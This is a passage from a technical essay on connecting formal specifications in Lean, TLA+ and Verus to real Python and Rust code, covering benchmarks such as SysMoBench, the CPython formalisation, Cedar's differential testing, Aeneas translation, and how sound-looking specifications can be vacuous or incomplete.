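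The theorem also has the test's omissions. It doesn't require the pieces to have length n, so a function that returned the whole list as a single piece would satisfy it. This may be good enough for a test, since the person who wrote `chunks` was trying to write the right function and other tests probably check the lengths. But the theorem is too weak to be the only specification given to an agent.

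FVSpec, a benchmark for AI verification of real-world code, applies this kind of translation on a large scale. Its developers collected 7,413 distinct property-based tests from public Python repositories. Their agents translated 2,623 of them (35 percent) into 9,415 Lean statements, often several per test, with `sorry` in place of the proofs.

The low share shows that property tests are much harder to convert than fuzz tests. Anthropic's project could use one machine model and much the same property for every library. A property test is ordinary Python code, so an agent has to work out which property the code expresses, build a Lean model of the Python it uses, and handle side effects such as writing to a file. In the example above, someone also has to write `chunks` in Lean, and the theorem applies to the Python function only if the Lean version behaves the same way.

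### Models that describe the textbook instead of the code

A program contains far more information than its tests. In principle, a model can read the code and write a formal description of what it does, but it may instead reproduce a description of a similar program from its training data.

In SIGOPS's *Can LLMs model real world systems in TLA+*, a research team describes asking Claude for a TLA+ specification of the code that Etcd, a distributed database, uses to run Raft. Raft is a well-known protocol that lets several machines agree on the same sequence of changes. Claude's specification passed the syntax checks and ran in TLC, the model checker for TLA+. But it was essentially the specification from the appendix of the original Raft paper, and it contained very little about how Etcd works.

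The team's benchmark, *SysMoBench* (2025), measures how common this is. It has eleven systems written in Rust, Go, C and Java, ranging from a 175-line distributed queue to the 5,360 lines that ZooKeeper, a coordination service, uses to elect a leader. Etcd's Raft code is 2,159 lines of Go. A language model writes a TLA+ specification for each system, and the benchmark scores it in four phases. SIGOPS reports these results for a more recent group of eleven models:

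| Phase | What it checks | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Syntax | Whether the specification compiles | Near 100% for most models |
| Runtime | Whether TLC can execute it without errors | 30% to 92% |
| Conformance | Whether its steps match recorded steps of the real system | About 46% on average |
| Invariants | Whether it satisfies key safety and liveness properties | About 41% on average |

To measure conformance, the team records real runs of the system and cuts them into single steps, each with the state before it, the action, and the state after it. TLC checks whether the same action in the specification can lead from the first state to the second. This gives a pass rate for every action, so the team can see which part of the specification is wrong.

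Two mistakes in Claude Sonnet's specification of ZooKeeper's leader election show what the other checks miss. When a server receives a new vote from another server, the real code overwrites the sender's old vote. The specification put all votes into a set and kept the old one too, as many textbook examples do, so it could count votes that the real system had thrown away. The second mistake was in how it handled election rounds. In the real system, a server in round 1 that receives a message from round 2 moves to round 2 and then handles the message. The specification didn't let the server handle such a message at all, which ruled out something that happens in every election.

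Both versions are sensible TLA+, and a reviewer who knew the protocol but not the code might well approve either. A valid proof about either version could still be wrong about ZooKeeper.

Scores were high on simple locks and much lower on large distributed systems. Claude Sonnet 4.6 got 25 percent overall on two of the hardest. These scores, including the 46 percent, are a poor guide to what a good agent can do now, because the language models were tested without an agent's tools. SIGOPS reports that coding agents such as Claude Code and Codex can already read a repository and decide what to model. Specula, the team's specialised agent, gets full scores for conformance and invariants on the current tasks.

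A full score has limits too. The conformance phase can't test an action that the recorded runs never perform. In one case, no recorded run used a particular way to acquire a lock, so that action went untested. The team also has to simplify the system's state by hand. If it reduces a log to its length and last entry, the comparison can't detect a mistake about an entry in the middle. Specula's developers also built the benchmark, so it would be useful to test the agent on systems that other people choose.

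### Copying a program and testing the copy

An unfaithful description of code can still help find bugs. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, had Claude Opus 5.5 formalise the Claude Agent SDK in Lean and sometimes TLA+, which led to 16 proposed changes that fixed bugs and race conditions. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, accept that these bugs are real but point out that the formal version is only Claude's interpretation of the code. It could leave out an error path, for example, and the proofs would still go through. Anyone can check a suspected bug against the real program, but finding no bugs in the formal version is much weaker evidence that the program has none, because a bug may be in a part that Claude left out.

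In *Formalizing CPython*, Andrews and Zhang (2026) tried to make such a copy reliable enough to support proofs. CPython is a natural choice because, in practice, "Python" means whatever CPython does. The reference manual gives little detail on odd cases, such as an object that changes a dictionary while being looked up in it.

Opus 5.5 agents work through CPython function by function. An agent first rewrites the function in Lean line by line, including its error messages. It then runs the copy and real Python on at least 50,000 tricky inputs, and treats any disagreement as a mistake in the copy. After these tests, the agent states a property that should always hold and tries to prove it. If the property is false, the agent proves that it is false. Finally, a second agent compares the first agent's work with the original and tries to find flaws in that work.

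One example is the C function that calculates how many numbers are in a `range`. For the range from 0 up to 10 in steps of 3, it computes 1 + (10 − 1 − 0) / 3, which is 4, for the numbers 0, 3, 6 and 9. C's unsigned integers wrap around to zero when they get too large, and the Lean copy does the same. A copy that used ordinary Lean integers would be simpler, but a proof about it wouldn't show that the wrapping is harmless. When the numbers are too large for this function, CPython switches to a slower one. The proof covers both functions and the switch, and shows that the count is always right.

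By November 2026, 4,071 functions had passed review, about 16 percent of the CPython code that has anything to check. Coverage was 35 percent for the built-in types but only 10 percent for the interpreter core. The Lean code had 613,318 lines, with 18,898 theorems and lemmas. The work also produced 418 bug reports. Most are minor, but about 55 describe ways for ordinary Python code to crash the interpreter or corrupt memory.

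A faithful copy reproduces the original's bugs, so it can't reveal them by itself. An agent finds them by proposing a property and discovering that the copy violates it. The agent therefore has to work out what Python should do, which turned out to be harder than copying what it does. In the first attempt, Andrews and Zhang asked for at least one theorem about every function. The agents did so, but a separate review rejected more than half of the functions it examined. In one file, only 21 percent passed. A typical weak theorem was that if a function returns a number, the number is at least zero. A function that always crashes satisfies this, because it never returns a number.

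For each theorem, the reviewing agent now checks whether a broken version of the function could also satisfy it. The theorem that `range` always returns the right count rules out three broken versions that the weak theorem allows: one that always crashes, one that returns 0 for very large numbers, and one that is off by one when counting down.

This raised the number of functions the reviewer accepted in the file that implements Python's types from none of 142 in the first round to 135 by the fifth. But in the file for enumerations, the number fell from 35 of 39 to 29 before reaching 37 in the ninth round. Drops happen when a reviewer discovers that an accepted proof is wrong about real Python and removes everything that relied on it. Since reviewers have accepted wrong proofs before, some of the 4,071 functions probably have mistakes that nobody has found.

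Even when the copy has been tested, a valid proof about it can be wrong about the real code. In the copy of Python's fast JSON encoder, every request for memory succeeds, so a proof that was valid for the copy didn't hold for the real encoder. Andrews and Zhang now also run every accepted statement against real Python, which caught this proof and several others.

### Generating the theorem from the program

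When the task is to translate or optimise a program, the new program should do the same as the old one. A tool can write that requirement automatically, so nobody needs to propose properties. Theorem's *lf-lean* tests this on *Logical Foundations*, a textbook on programming and proof written in Rocq. Agents translated all 1,276 of its statements into Lean, and a tool called rocq-dove generated the theorem that a correct translation of each statement has to satisfy.

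An agent receives the Rocq source and the generated theorem, and writes the Lean translation. Another tool then imports the translation into Rocq, where the agent proves that the two versions are equivalent. Finally, rocq-dove checks that the proof is valid, proves the generated theorem, and adds no unsupported assumptions. If any check fails, the agent tries again.

The hard part is defining "equivalent". Rocq treats two datatypes as different even if the same definition appears in two files, so plain equality is too strict. rocq-dove requires an isomorphism, which is a pair of functions that convert values between the two types, such that converting a value there and back returns the original. A value a in the source then matches a value b in the translation if converting a gives b.

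This standard works for data but is far too loose for theorem statements. In Lean, any two proofs of the same statement are equal, so a true statement behaves like a type with exactly one value, and any two such types are isomorphic. By that standard, `2 = 2` is a correct translation of `1 = 1`, and `True` is a correct translation of "my C++ compiler is correct" if the compiler is correct.

rocq-dove therefore requires the parts of a statement to match as well. If the source has a type F(A, B), its translation must have the form F′(A′, B′), where A matches A′ and B matches B′. F′ must also correspond to F on all other matching arguments:

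(C ≅ C′) → (D ≅ D′) → (F(C, D) ≅ F′(C′, D′))

An agent can no longer replace a difficult statement with an easy one that happens to be true.

The agents translated and verified 1,237 statements, or 97 percent, without help. Six very hard statements were holding up 33 others. People solved those six in about 15 hours, and the agents then finished the rest. Theorem estimates that the same work by hand would have taken about 2.75 person-years, mostly for the proofs. The claimed 350-fold speed-up depends on that estimate, so it is only approximate. The equivalence proofs are about 215,000 lines long, for 6,000 lines of Rocq statements.

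The work had to be broken up because more than 90 percent of the statements depend on earlier ones, and no attempt succeeded when a model had to handle more than nine dependencies at once. The agents received the earlier statements already translated and verified, so they only had to handle one new statement at a time.

Theorem argues that this keeps human review from growing with the number of programs, because people review the generator once and it can then produce a specification for any program in the source language. For a company with a lot of old code to translate, that would be much less work than writing a specification for each program.

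But Rocq to Lean is a favourable case, because both languages already have exact mathematical meanings and a tool for importing Lean into Rocq existed. A similar generator for C or Python would first need a formal semantics of that language. Theorem also acknowledges that textbook exercises are not real-world software.

The method applies most clearly to changes that are supposed to preserve behaviour. Theorem suggests that much of the work on new features also involves transforming existing ones, so much of the new specification would follow from the old. That may be true of some features, but the old program doesn't determine what the new part should do or show which of its own behaviours are mistakes. If the old program rounds a tax payment the wrong way, a correct translation has to do the same, and the proof will fail if an agent fixes the error.

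## Connecting the definitions to code in another language

A theorem about Lean definitions guarantees nothing about a Rust or Python program until something connects the two. A developer can trust the agent to follow the definitions, or can run both versions on the same inputs and compare the results. A stronger method is to translate the program into Lean mechanically and prove the theorem about the translation. The developer can also write both the specification and the program in one language from the start.

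A function that calculates how much of a customer's quota is left shows why the connection matters. Here is a definition in Lean, followed by what looks like the same function in Rust:

```lean
def remaining (limit used : Nat) : Nat := limit - used
```

```rust
fn remaining(limit: u32, used: u32) -> u32 { limit - used }
```

If the limit is 3 and the customer has used 5, the Lean version returns 0, because subtraction on natural numbers stops at zero. In a debug build, the Rust version stops with an error (a panic). In a release build with the default settings, it wraps around and returns 4,294,967,294, so a customer over the limit gets four billion more units. Writing `limit.saturating_sub(used)` in Rust would match the Lean version.

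### How meaning changes between languages

Arithmetic in Lean returns a value for every input, which is convenient in proofs. Python and Rust raise errors in some of the same places, and they don't always agree with each other either:

| Calculation | Lean | Python | Rust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 − 5 (`Nat` in Lean, `u32` in Rust) | 0 | −2 | panic or 4,294,967,294 |
| 7 ÷ 0, in whole numbers | 0 | exception | panic |
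| (−7) % 3 | 2 | 2 | −1 |
| 7 % (−3) | 1 | −2 | 1 |

In Lean, Rust and Python, `a % b` gives the remainder r in a = b·q + r, where q is the whole-number quotient, but the three languages round the quotient differently. For example, −7 divided by 3 is about −2.33. Rust rounds this towards zero, to −2, so the remainder is −7 + 6 = −1. Python rounds it down to −3, so the remainder is −7 + 9 = 2. Lean uses the quotient that keeps the remainder from being negative, which here is also −3. For 7 divided by −3, Lean and Rust both use −2 and give a remainder of 1, while Python uses −3 and gives −2.

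Lean and Rust therefore agree whenever the first number isn't negative, and Lean and Python agree whenever the second is positive. An agent that tests only positive numbers will see no difference. Suppose a calendar program numbers the weekdays from 0 to 6 and finds the weekday ten days before day 2 by computing (2 − 10) % 7. Lean and Python return 6, but Rust returns −1, which isn't a weekday. Rust's `rem_euclid` method follows Lean's rule.

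Lean's natural numbers and Python's integers have no upper limit, but a Rust `u64` stops at 2⁶⁴ − 1. A specification can instead use Lean's 64-bit type, `UInt64`, which wraps around to zero past that same maximum. This is closer to how the machine works, but it makes wrapping part of the requirement, which people rarely want.

Floating-point numbers cause a different problem, because they are approximations. In both Python and Rust, 0.1 + 0.2 gives 0.30000000000000004, and (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives a slightly different total from 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3). A specification that uses exact real numbers would reject both totals, so its author has to decide how much error to allow. Floating-point types also include NaN ("not a number"), a value for results such as 0 divided by 0. NaN is not less than or equal to anything, even itself. If a list contains NaN, no element satisfies a definition like `IsLargest`,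 which requires every element to be at most the answer.

### Letting the agent read the definitions

The weakest connection is to give the agent the Lean file and ask for a Rust program. The Rust compiler checks the types, but nothing checks whether the program follows the definitions.

A formal definition is still a better instruction than a vague sentence. The Lean version of `remaining` specifies what happens when a customer goes over the limit, which "return the unused quota" does not. But the agent has to account for the difference between Lean's minus sign and Rust's every time. GitHub Next's *PDD Kit* (2026) describes the same weakness in the group's earlier planning tool, Chopin. A Chopin plan is supposed to be the contract a team gives its coding agent, but "nothing constrains the agent to follow it".

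Proofs in the Lean file don't help with this. Suppose the file includes a valid theorem that `remaining` never exceeds the limit. The Rust function can still return four billion, because the theorem is only about the Lean function. The proof can even make the problem worse, because a reader who sees a checked theorem in the same project may assume it covers the Rust code.

### Differential testing

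Differential testing runs the reference model and the real program on the same generated inputs. If their outputs differ, at least one of them is wrong, though the test doesn't show which. A relation can replace the model if a computer can check it. The test then runs only the real program and checks whether each input and its output satisfy the relation.

Random pairs of numbers would expose the bug in `remaining` almost immediately, since the second number is larger about half the time. But if the generator produced only realistic accounts, and the developer assumed that real customers never go over their limit, the two versions would agree on every test and the developer would miss the bug.

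Each generated test input for Cedar, Amazon's authorisation language, consists of policies, a request, and a store of data about users and resources. If the generator made these independently, most policies would refer to users or attributes that don't exist, and the tests would mainly exercise the error handling. Disselkoen and colleagues therefore generate a schema first, which might require every task list to have an owner. They then generate data that fits the schema, and finally policies and requests that use the data, such as a policy that lets owners edit their own lists.

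A second generator uses names from the schema but allows type errors, such as comparing a user with a number. The team hoped this generator would be enough by itself, because their fuzzing tool favours inputs that reach new code. But the type-directed generator reached more of the core logic and found bugs faster, so they kept both.

Reaching every line of code wasn't enough either. In a typical run of the type-directed generator, 35.5 percent of the policy conditions were just `true` or `false`, which tests very little. The team added a generator that produces expressions of every type, and 9.7 percent of its Boolean expressions were just `true` or `false`.

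Testing the Lean and Rust versions against each other revealed ten bugs, six in the part that makes authorisation decisions and four in the validator. For example, the Rust code accepted octal numbers in IPv4 addresses, but the Lean model didn't. Sometimes the error was in the model, which serves as the specification, as when it rejected `::`, a valid IPv6 address.

One disagreement was about a string-length method in an unreleased version of Cedar. Lean's `String.length` counts Unicode code points, while Rust's `len` counts bytes. For the French flag emoji, which looks like one character, Lean would return 2 and Rust would return 8. The team dropped the method after agreeing that it confused users more than it helped them.

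Property tests on the Rust code alone found another 11 bugs, mostly in the parser. Disselkoen and colleagues list nine bugs that all of this testing missed. Three appeared only on inputs that the generators almost never produced. These include the one that could make the validator run forever, which the team found while writing proofs. Another three appeared only on malformed input, which the generators weren't designed to produce, and the last three were in functions that the tests never called.

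Running the tests for longer helps only with rare inputs, and often not by much. If a random input triggers a bug with probability p, then n independent tests all miss it with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If one input in ten million triggers the bug, a run of a million inputs misses it about 90 percent of the time, and a run of ten million misses it 37 percent of the time.

The probability p depends on the generator. *Underpinning Property-Based Testing* (Ng, Mittelman and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example of a generator that returns 0 half the time, and otherwise calls itself and adds one to the result. It can produce every natural number, but it produces n with probability 1/2ⁿ⁺¹. A number above 30 appears about once in two billion tries, so testing will probably miss any bug that only such a number triggers.

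Ng and colleagues wrote a Lean library, Basalt, in which developers can prove facts about these probabilities, and tried it on Cedar. Cedar's hand-written policy generator had taken about six months to draft and was about 5,400 lines long. It had needed changes in 39 of the 41 months since its first release. To replace it, Claude Opus 5.0 restated the validator's rules as 159 relations and proved that they match the original functions. A tool named Specimen then derived a generator from the relations in 57 seconds.

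A language model also proved some bounds on what the new generator produces. For example, at least 27 percent of the schemas it generates allow more than one combination of user type, action and resource type, provided its settings permit such schemas. These proofs rule out some blind spots that the Cedar team previously had to fix by hand. They don't show that the new generator finds more bugs than the old one.

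Crichton, whose comparison of Verus and Lean comes up below, calls differential testing a workaround, but it's very useful because the program can be in any language that can exchange inputs and outputs with Lean. Käldström (2026) reports in *Verifying Cedar Policy’s correctness with property-based and differential response testing* that Cedar's tests run for about 12 hours every night, and that the project makes no release unless they pass. The saved test cases have also made it practical to write a second version of Cedar's authorisation engine, in Go. An agent that implements the same definitions in several languages could likewise use one set of tests for all of them.

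The tests can't reveal a mistake that both versions share. Shared mistakes are more likely when an agent writes the program by reading the model than when two people write the two versions independently.

### Translating Rust into Lean

To cover every input, the developer needs a proof about the program itself. The tool Aeneas makes this possible for Rust by translating the code into Lean. The agent can write ordinary Rust, and the proof comes afterwards.

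A tool called Charon simplifies the Rust compiler's intermediate version of the program, and Aeneas turns the result into Lean functions, with loops becoming recursive functions. Rust's ownership rules make the translation much easier than it would be for C. While a Rust function has permission to change a piece of data, no other part of the program can access that data. Aeneas can therefore replace a function that changes its argument with one that takes the old value and returns the new one, so the Lean version has no pointers or memory.

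Any operation that might fail returns a `Result`. This is either `ok` with a value, `fail` for a panic, or `div` for a computation that never finishes. In slightly simplified form, the Rust version of `remaining` and its theorem would look like this:

```lean
def remaining_rs (limit used : U32) : Result U32 :=
  limit - used

theorem remaining_rs_correct (limit used : U32) :
    ∃ r, remaining_rs limit used = ok r ∧
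      r.val = remaining limit.val used.val := by
  sorry
```

`U32` is Aeneas's model of Rust's 32-bit integers, and `.val` converts one to a natural number. The theorem requires the Rust function to succeed and return the same number as the Lean definition. It is false because the translated function returns `fail` when the limit is 3 and the use is 5. An agent that tries to prove it will get stuck and find the bug, and can then fix the Rust code or add the precondition `used ≤ limit`. The precondition changes the requirement, because every caller then has to check for customers over the limit.

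Such a theorem can be too weak if it doesn't require the function to return a result. *A Rust-to-Lean Verification Pipeline with AI Provers* (Klaus, Conejero and Tolmach, 2026) describes two theorems about a function in Plonky3, a Rust toolkit for cryptographic proofs. The function subtracts one height from another, which can underflow just as `remaining` can. Each theorem states that if the function returns a result, the result is below some limit. An AI prover called Aleph proved both and found that one of them didn't need any assumption about the heights. But both theorems would also hold for a function that always panicked, as would the weak theorems in the CPython project. The theorem about `remaining_rs` wouldn't, because it requires the function to return `ok`.

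Translation has caught bugs in cryptographic code. In Rust code for the FrodoKEM encryption algorithm, Ho and colleagues found a mistake in a function that compares two arrays of 16-bit numbers. It should return 255 if they are equal and 0 if they aren't. The function first collects every bit position in which the arrays differ into a number called `diff`, and then computes:

```rust
((diff as u32).wrapping_sub(1) >> 8) as u8
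```

If the arrays are equal, `diff` is 0. Subtracting 1 wraps around to a number whose bits are all ones, and after the shift the last eight bits give 255, which correctly signals equality. But if one array contains only 0 and the other only 65,535, `diff` is 65,535. Subtracting 1 and shifting right by eight bits also gives 255, so the function reports that the arrays are equal. The correct shift is 16 bits. The function helps decide whether a decrypted message is genuine, and Ho and colleagues call the bug dangerous because the code could return a value that depends on a secret even after the check should have failed. Random tests would probably have found this bug too, since two long unrelated arrays usually differ somewhere in every bit position. After the fix, Aeneas's tactics proved the function correct automatically.

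Agents can now write many of these proofs easily. *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (Serbanuta, Xu and colleagues, 2026) used modified versions of Charon and Aeneas on a benchmark of 1,007 competitive programming problems with solutions in Rust. Claude Opus 5.5 proved all 1,325 resulting theorems in about 35 hours, at a median cost of $1.20 each. The agents couldn't change the code or the theorem statements.

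The proofs depend on the translation being right. To test this, Serbanuta and colleagues ran the Lean translations of 105 programs on 19,555 test cases, and every result matched the Rust program's. This is differential testing again, but of a translator that applies rules rather than of an agent's own translation. As Tolmach and Klaus point out, developers who find a bug in a translation rule can fix it for every program that uses the rule, while a language model can make a different mistake each time. The tests covered only about a tenth of the programs, which were all small and self-contained. For 27 problems, the code or specification had to change before the tools could handle them.

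Besides Charon and Aeneas, Ho and colleagues list the Rust compiler and handwritten models of standard library functions among the things they trust. They also needed 133 models to describe the special processor instructions that Microsoft's SymCrypt library uses. For 122 of these, they wrote ordinary Rust code that follows the processor manual and compared its results with real hardware; the other 11 are axioms.

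Aeneas also can't translate all Rust code. It doesn't support raw pointers, concurrency or interior mutability, which lets code change data through a shared reference, and it has only limited support for `unsafe` code, where programmers take over some of the compiler's safety checks. Klaus and colleagues couldn't translate one of Plonky3's generic functions, `fold_matrix`, which works with many kinds of number, so they rewrote its mathematical core as a simpler function that uses only 64-bit integers. They proved that none of the simpler function's 13 arithmetic operations overflows and that its result matches the mathematical definition. They consider the two functions equivalent, but the proof covers only the simpler one. Unless they also test the two against each other, the link between the definition and the code that actually runs still depends on someone reading that code.

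Another tool, hax, can translate the same Rust code for several provers. Bhargavan, Buyse and colleagues designed it this way because different provers suit different goals, such as checking a security protocol or proving a function correct (*hax*). However, *Verification Facade* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports three kinds of mismatch between Rust programs and hax's translations of them into F\*, another proof language. One kind arises when steps in the translation distort the program. Kobeissi studied the F\* output, so the findings may not apply to Lean. Klaus and colleagues, who used hax for several of their Lean proofs, kept to simple functions with bounded loops, where they consider its translation reliable.

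Neither tool handles Python. Ng and colleagues mention a system for Python and other languages that a large technology company uses to prove properties of programs. It is built on Strata, a verification language written in Lean. But for most Python projects, differential testing is probably the strongest practical connection today.

### One language for the specification and the code

With Verus, the developer writes the specification next to the Rust code, and the verifier checks the code directly:

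```rust
fn remaining(limit: u32, used: u32) -> (r: u32)
    requires used <= limit,
    ensures r == limit - used,
{
    limit - used
}
```

The `requires` line is the precondition and the `ensures` line is the postcondition. If the developer deletes the `requires` line, Verus rejects the function because the subtraction could underflow.

According to the official guide to Verus, specifications and proofs use Rust's syntax. But the same expression can have different meanings in a specification and in executable code. In the `ensures` line, `limit - used` is mathematical subtraction and can be negative, while in the function body it is subtraction on 32-bit integers.

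*Proof-Oriented Programming in Verus vs. Lean* (Crichton, 2026) compares the two approaches by writing the same data structure, a bitset, twice. A bitset stores a set of small numbers as bits in 64-bit words. To record that 70 is in the set, it sets bit 6 of word 1, because 70 = 64·1 + 6. The specification requires the bitset to behave like an ordinary mathematical set.

Even the calculation of the number of words differs between the two versions. A bitset for d possible numbers needs d/64 words, rounded up. Crichton's Lean version calculates this as (d + 63) / 64, which is correct for every d because natural numbers have no upper limit. In Rust, d + 63 overflows if d is less than 63 below the largest integer. For example, if the integers were 8-bit and d were 200, d + 63 would wrap around from 263 to 7, and 7 / 64 rounds down to zero words instead of the correct four. Verus doesn't allow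 the overflow, so Crichton divides first and adds one if there is a remainder. Rust has a built-in function for this, `div_ceil`, but Verus's library doesn't yet include a formal description of it.

The Lean version is easier to specify. The type `Bitset d` includes the size, so the type alone determines the number of words. Every bitset also contains a proof that the unused bits at the end are zero, so a program can't construct an invalid one. In the Verus version, Crichton wrote these rules as a separate function called `wf` and repeated it as a condition on the bitset's methods. Verus can attach such a rule to the type, but that feature worked badly with the operation that combines two sets. The Verus version also needs annotations that control how the solver uses statements about all words and bits.

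The Rust version uses memory more efficiently because it stores the 64-bit words next to each other, while the simple Lean version stores each word as a separate object. Crichton would have needed a more specialised array type in Lean to match Rust. This is one small example, AI wrote most of the proofs, and Crichton knows Rust well, Lean moderately and Verus very little. The overflow and memory differences come from the languages themselves, but the amount of work might be different for a Verus expert.

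When choosing a tool, how easy it makes proofs for agents seems to matter less than it did. GPT-5.5, the best model in the original evaluation on the competitive programming benchmark, produced an accepted Verus proof on its first attempt for 14 percent of problems. Serbanuta and colleagues later gave Claude Opus 5.5 the 50 problems with the longest Verus proofs, and it proved 49 of them in Verus. The choice now depends more on what the developer is willing to trust and where the program has to run.

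Verus suits agents that already write Rust. In GitHub Next's prototype PDD Kit, a team agrees on a plan, then an agent writes the code and a proof that Verus checks. Tests cover whatever can't be proved. But a precondition protects a function only from callers that Verus has also checked. It isn't in the compiled program, so unverified code can still call `remaining` with 3 and 5 and get about four billion. A function that unverified code will call should check its own inputs.

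The developer can also write the whole program in Lean, so that the theorem is about the same definition that the compiler turns into a running program. A commenter on the LessWrong post *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust* argues that this leaves only compiler bugs, which every language has. That is nearly right, but Lean also replaces some definitions, including arithmetic on large natural numbers, with hand-written code for speed, and the proofs don't cover that code.

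Disselkoen and colleagues considered this for Cedar in 2024 and decided against it. Few developers knew Lean, it lacked many libraries, and debugging could have meant reading C code that Lean generated. The lack of libraries, at least, is less of a problem now. Leangineering's *I built the RealWorld app in Lean 4* (2026) describes a complete web application, with a server, a database and pages, written in Lean to meet the test suites of a well-known reference app. The application uses the web server that Lean's standard library gained in April 2026. But the developer proved only a few facts about the application, and the rest depends on the tests, as it would in any other language.

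### Files, networks and other effects

All the examples so far return the same output for the same input. Real programs also read files and exchange messages with other machines. A file can disappear between two reads, and a server can reply late or not at all. To prove anything about such a program, someone has to describe how the outside world might behave.

*A Correctness Approach for Modern Systems Software* (Brooker, 2026) combines several ways of connecting the definitions to the code. The program it describes lets several machines share a lock by recording the current holder in a database. Each machine holds the lock for a limited time, so a machine can check that it holds the lock, pause for a few seconds, and then act after another machine has taken over. The program therefore also offers a write that the database accepts only if the machine still holds the lock.

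The coding agent Kiro wrote the program in Rust, and Brooker hasn't read any of the implementation. One part of the program contains the locking algorithm and never touches the network, while the other communicates with the database. Aeneas translates the first part into Lean, where proofs show that it doesn't panic and that its core timing logic is correct.

Neither part shows by itself that two machines can't hold the lock at once, because that depends on how several copies of the program interact. Brooker therefore models the whole protocol separately in Veil, the Lean-based verifier for distributed systems. An exhaustive search of a small case with two machines checked more than ten million states and found no violation. Further proofs show that key properties hold for any number of machines, and another proof in Lean links the model to the translated Rust code.

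For the part that uses the network, Brooker relies on tests that run the program against a simulated database and inject failures and delays. During each run, the Lean code from the protocol model checks that the model allows each state. This resembles differential testing, but it suits programs whose results depend on timing, because it accepts any permitted behaviour instead of requiring one particular output.

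Brooker put in about three hours and Kiro about a day, which is less time than Brooker would have needed two years ago to write a solid first version by hand. Brooker expects the code to have fewer bugs for its size than anything else they have written in 30 years, but the program is new and this is still a prediction. Brooker wouldn't demand this much for most business software. The simulated database follows the specification's assumptions about how the real one behaves. If one of those assumptions is wrong, the lock can fail even if all the proofs and tests succeed.

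## How a valid definition can state the wrong requirement

A program that provably matches its definitions inherits any mistakes in them. A definition can compile, and an agent can prove a program correct against it, even if the definition allows results that nobody wants.

### Soundness, completeness and faithfulness

*Verus-SpecGym* (Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues, 2026) defines exactly when a specification is right. It treats the intended behaviour as a set I of pairs, each containing an allowed input and a correct output for it. For leftmost search, the set I pairs the input "k = 3, list 1, 3, 3, 7" with the output 1 but not with 2. The formal specification accepts its own set of pairs, F.

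- The specification is sound if F ⊆ I, meaning that it accepts only correct behaviour.
- It is complete if I ⊆ F, meaning that it accepts all correct behaviour.
- It is faithful if F = I.

(A theorem prover is sound in a different sense, if it never accepts a proof of a false statement. A sound prover can check proofs about an unsound specification.)

An unsound specification can certify a wrong program, because any pair in F but not in I is a wrong answer that the verifier accepts. If the specification is incomplete, the verifier can reject a correct program. People are more likely to notice this error, because an agent gets stuck trying to verify code that works, whereas a proof against an unsound specification may succeed without difficulty.

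Agarwal and colleagues apply the same test separately to the precondition and the postcondition. They illustrate it with four faulty specifications of leftmost search, in which the program should return −1 if k is absent:

| Faulty condition | Case that exposes it | Mistake | Type of fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| The list must be strictly increasing | 10, 20, 20, 20, 30 | Rejects a valid list | Incomplete precondition |
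| The list only needs the right length | 3, 2, 3 | Accepts an unsorted list | Unsound precondition |
| The output must be a position of k | k = 24 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, output −1 | Rejects the correct answer | Incomplete postcondition |
| The output can be any position of k | k = 20 in 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, output 3 | Accepts a wrong answer (the leftmost position is 1) | Unsound postcondition |

If the postcondition accepts any position of k, an agent can verify a binary search that stops as soon as it finds k. When k is 20 and the list is 10, 20, 20, 20, 30, that program looks in the middle first and returns 2 instead of 1, the first position of k counting from 0. If the postcondition always requires the output to be a position of k, no program can satisfy it when k is absent, so the agent can't finish the proof.

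For preconditions the effects are reversed, because a proof covers only the inputs that the precondition accepts. If the precondition requires a strictly increasing list, k occurs at most once, so any position of k is also the leftmost. An agent could therefore verify the careless binary search even with a correct postcondition, and the program would still be wrong on lists with repeated numbers. The unsound precondition, which accepts unsorted lists, makes a good program unprovable. Given 3, 2, 3 and k = 2, a correct binary search finds the 2 in the middle, looks to the left for an earlier one, finds only a 3, and reports that 2 is absent. An agent would have to give up binary search to handle unsorted lists, even though nobody will supply them.

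So a bad program can satisfy a specification that is sound as a whole. With the strictly increasing precondition, every pair in F is correct, but F omits every list with repeated numbers. A developer who wants to trust the program needs a precondition that accepts every allowed input and a postcondition that accepts only correct outputs.

### Assumptions that can never hold

The extreme case is a precondition that accepts no inputs. F is then empty, so the specification is sound by definition, and every program satisfies it vacuously because the precondition never holds.

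Cornish, Ghinassi and colleagues (2026), in *FaithformBench*, found a vacuous theorem in the output of Kimina, a language model trained to translate mathematics into Lean. They started with a correct step of reasoning: if 3^x = 5, then 3^(x+2) = 45, because adding 2 to the exponent multiplies the result by 9. They changed 45 to 51, which makes the step wrong, and asked Kimina to translate it. In simplified form, the result was:

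```lean
theorem step (x : Nat) (h : 3 ^ x = 5) :
    3 ^ (x + 2) = 51 := by
  sorry
```

This theorem is true because Kimina declared x a natural number, and no natural number satisfies 3^x = 5 (3¹ is 3 and 3² is 9). A prover can therefore derive a contradiction from `h`, and from that anything, including 51. When the step had 45, Kimina declared x a real number, so x ≈ 1.46 satisfies the assumption. With a real x, the version with 51 would be false and unprovable.

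Someone comparing the formula with the English sentence would find the same equation in both. The only mistake is in the type of x, which the English sentence does not specify.

Cornish and colleagues call this silent correction, because a wrong claim became a true theorem. When a correct claim becomes a false theorem, they call it error induction. A translation can also keep the truth value and lose the meaning, which they call semantic drift. Their example is a translator that turns every valid step into 0 = 0 and every invalid step into 0 = 1. Its output always has the right truth value but keeps almost nothing else of the original.

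An overlooked special case can also make the assumptions contradictory. *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman, 2026) describes a Lean problem about the smallest period of a sequence, the shortest shift that leaves it unchanged. The problem assumed that no number smaller than this period was also a period. But shifting a sequence by zero places never changes it, so zero is always a smaller period. The assumption could never hold, so a prover could derive whatever the problem asked for.

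Here is how the same thing could happen in the specification of a search program:

```lean
theorem search_correct (k : Nat) (xs : List Nat)
    (h : ∀ a ∈ xs, ∀ b ∈ xs, a < b) :
    IsFirstIndex k xs (search k xs) := by
  sorry
```

`h` was meant to require each element to be smaller than the ones after it. But it covers every pair, including an element paired with itself, and no number is smaller than itself, so only the empty list satisfies `h`. A `search` function that always returns `none` would meet this specification, because k is not in the empty list. A tool that only checked whether the assumptions can hold would find that the empty list satisfies them and report no problem.

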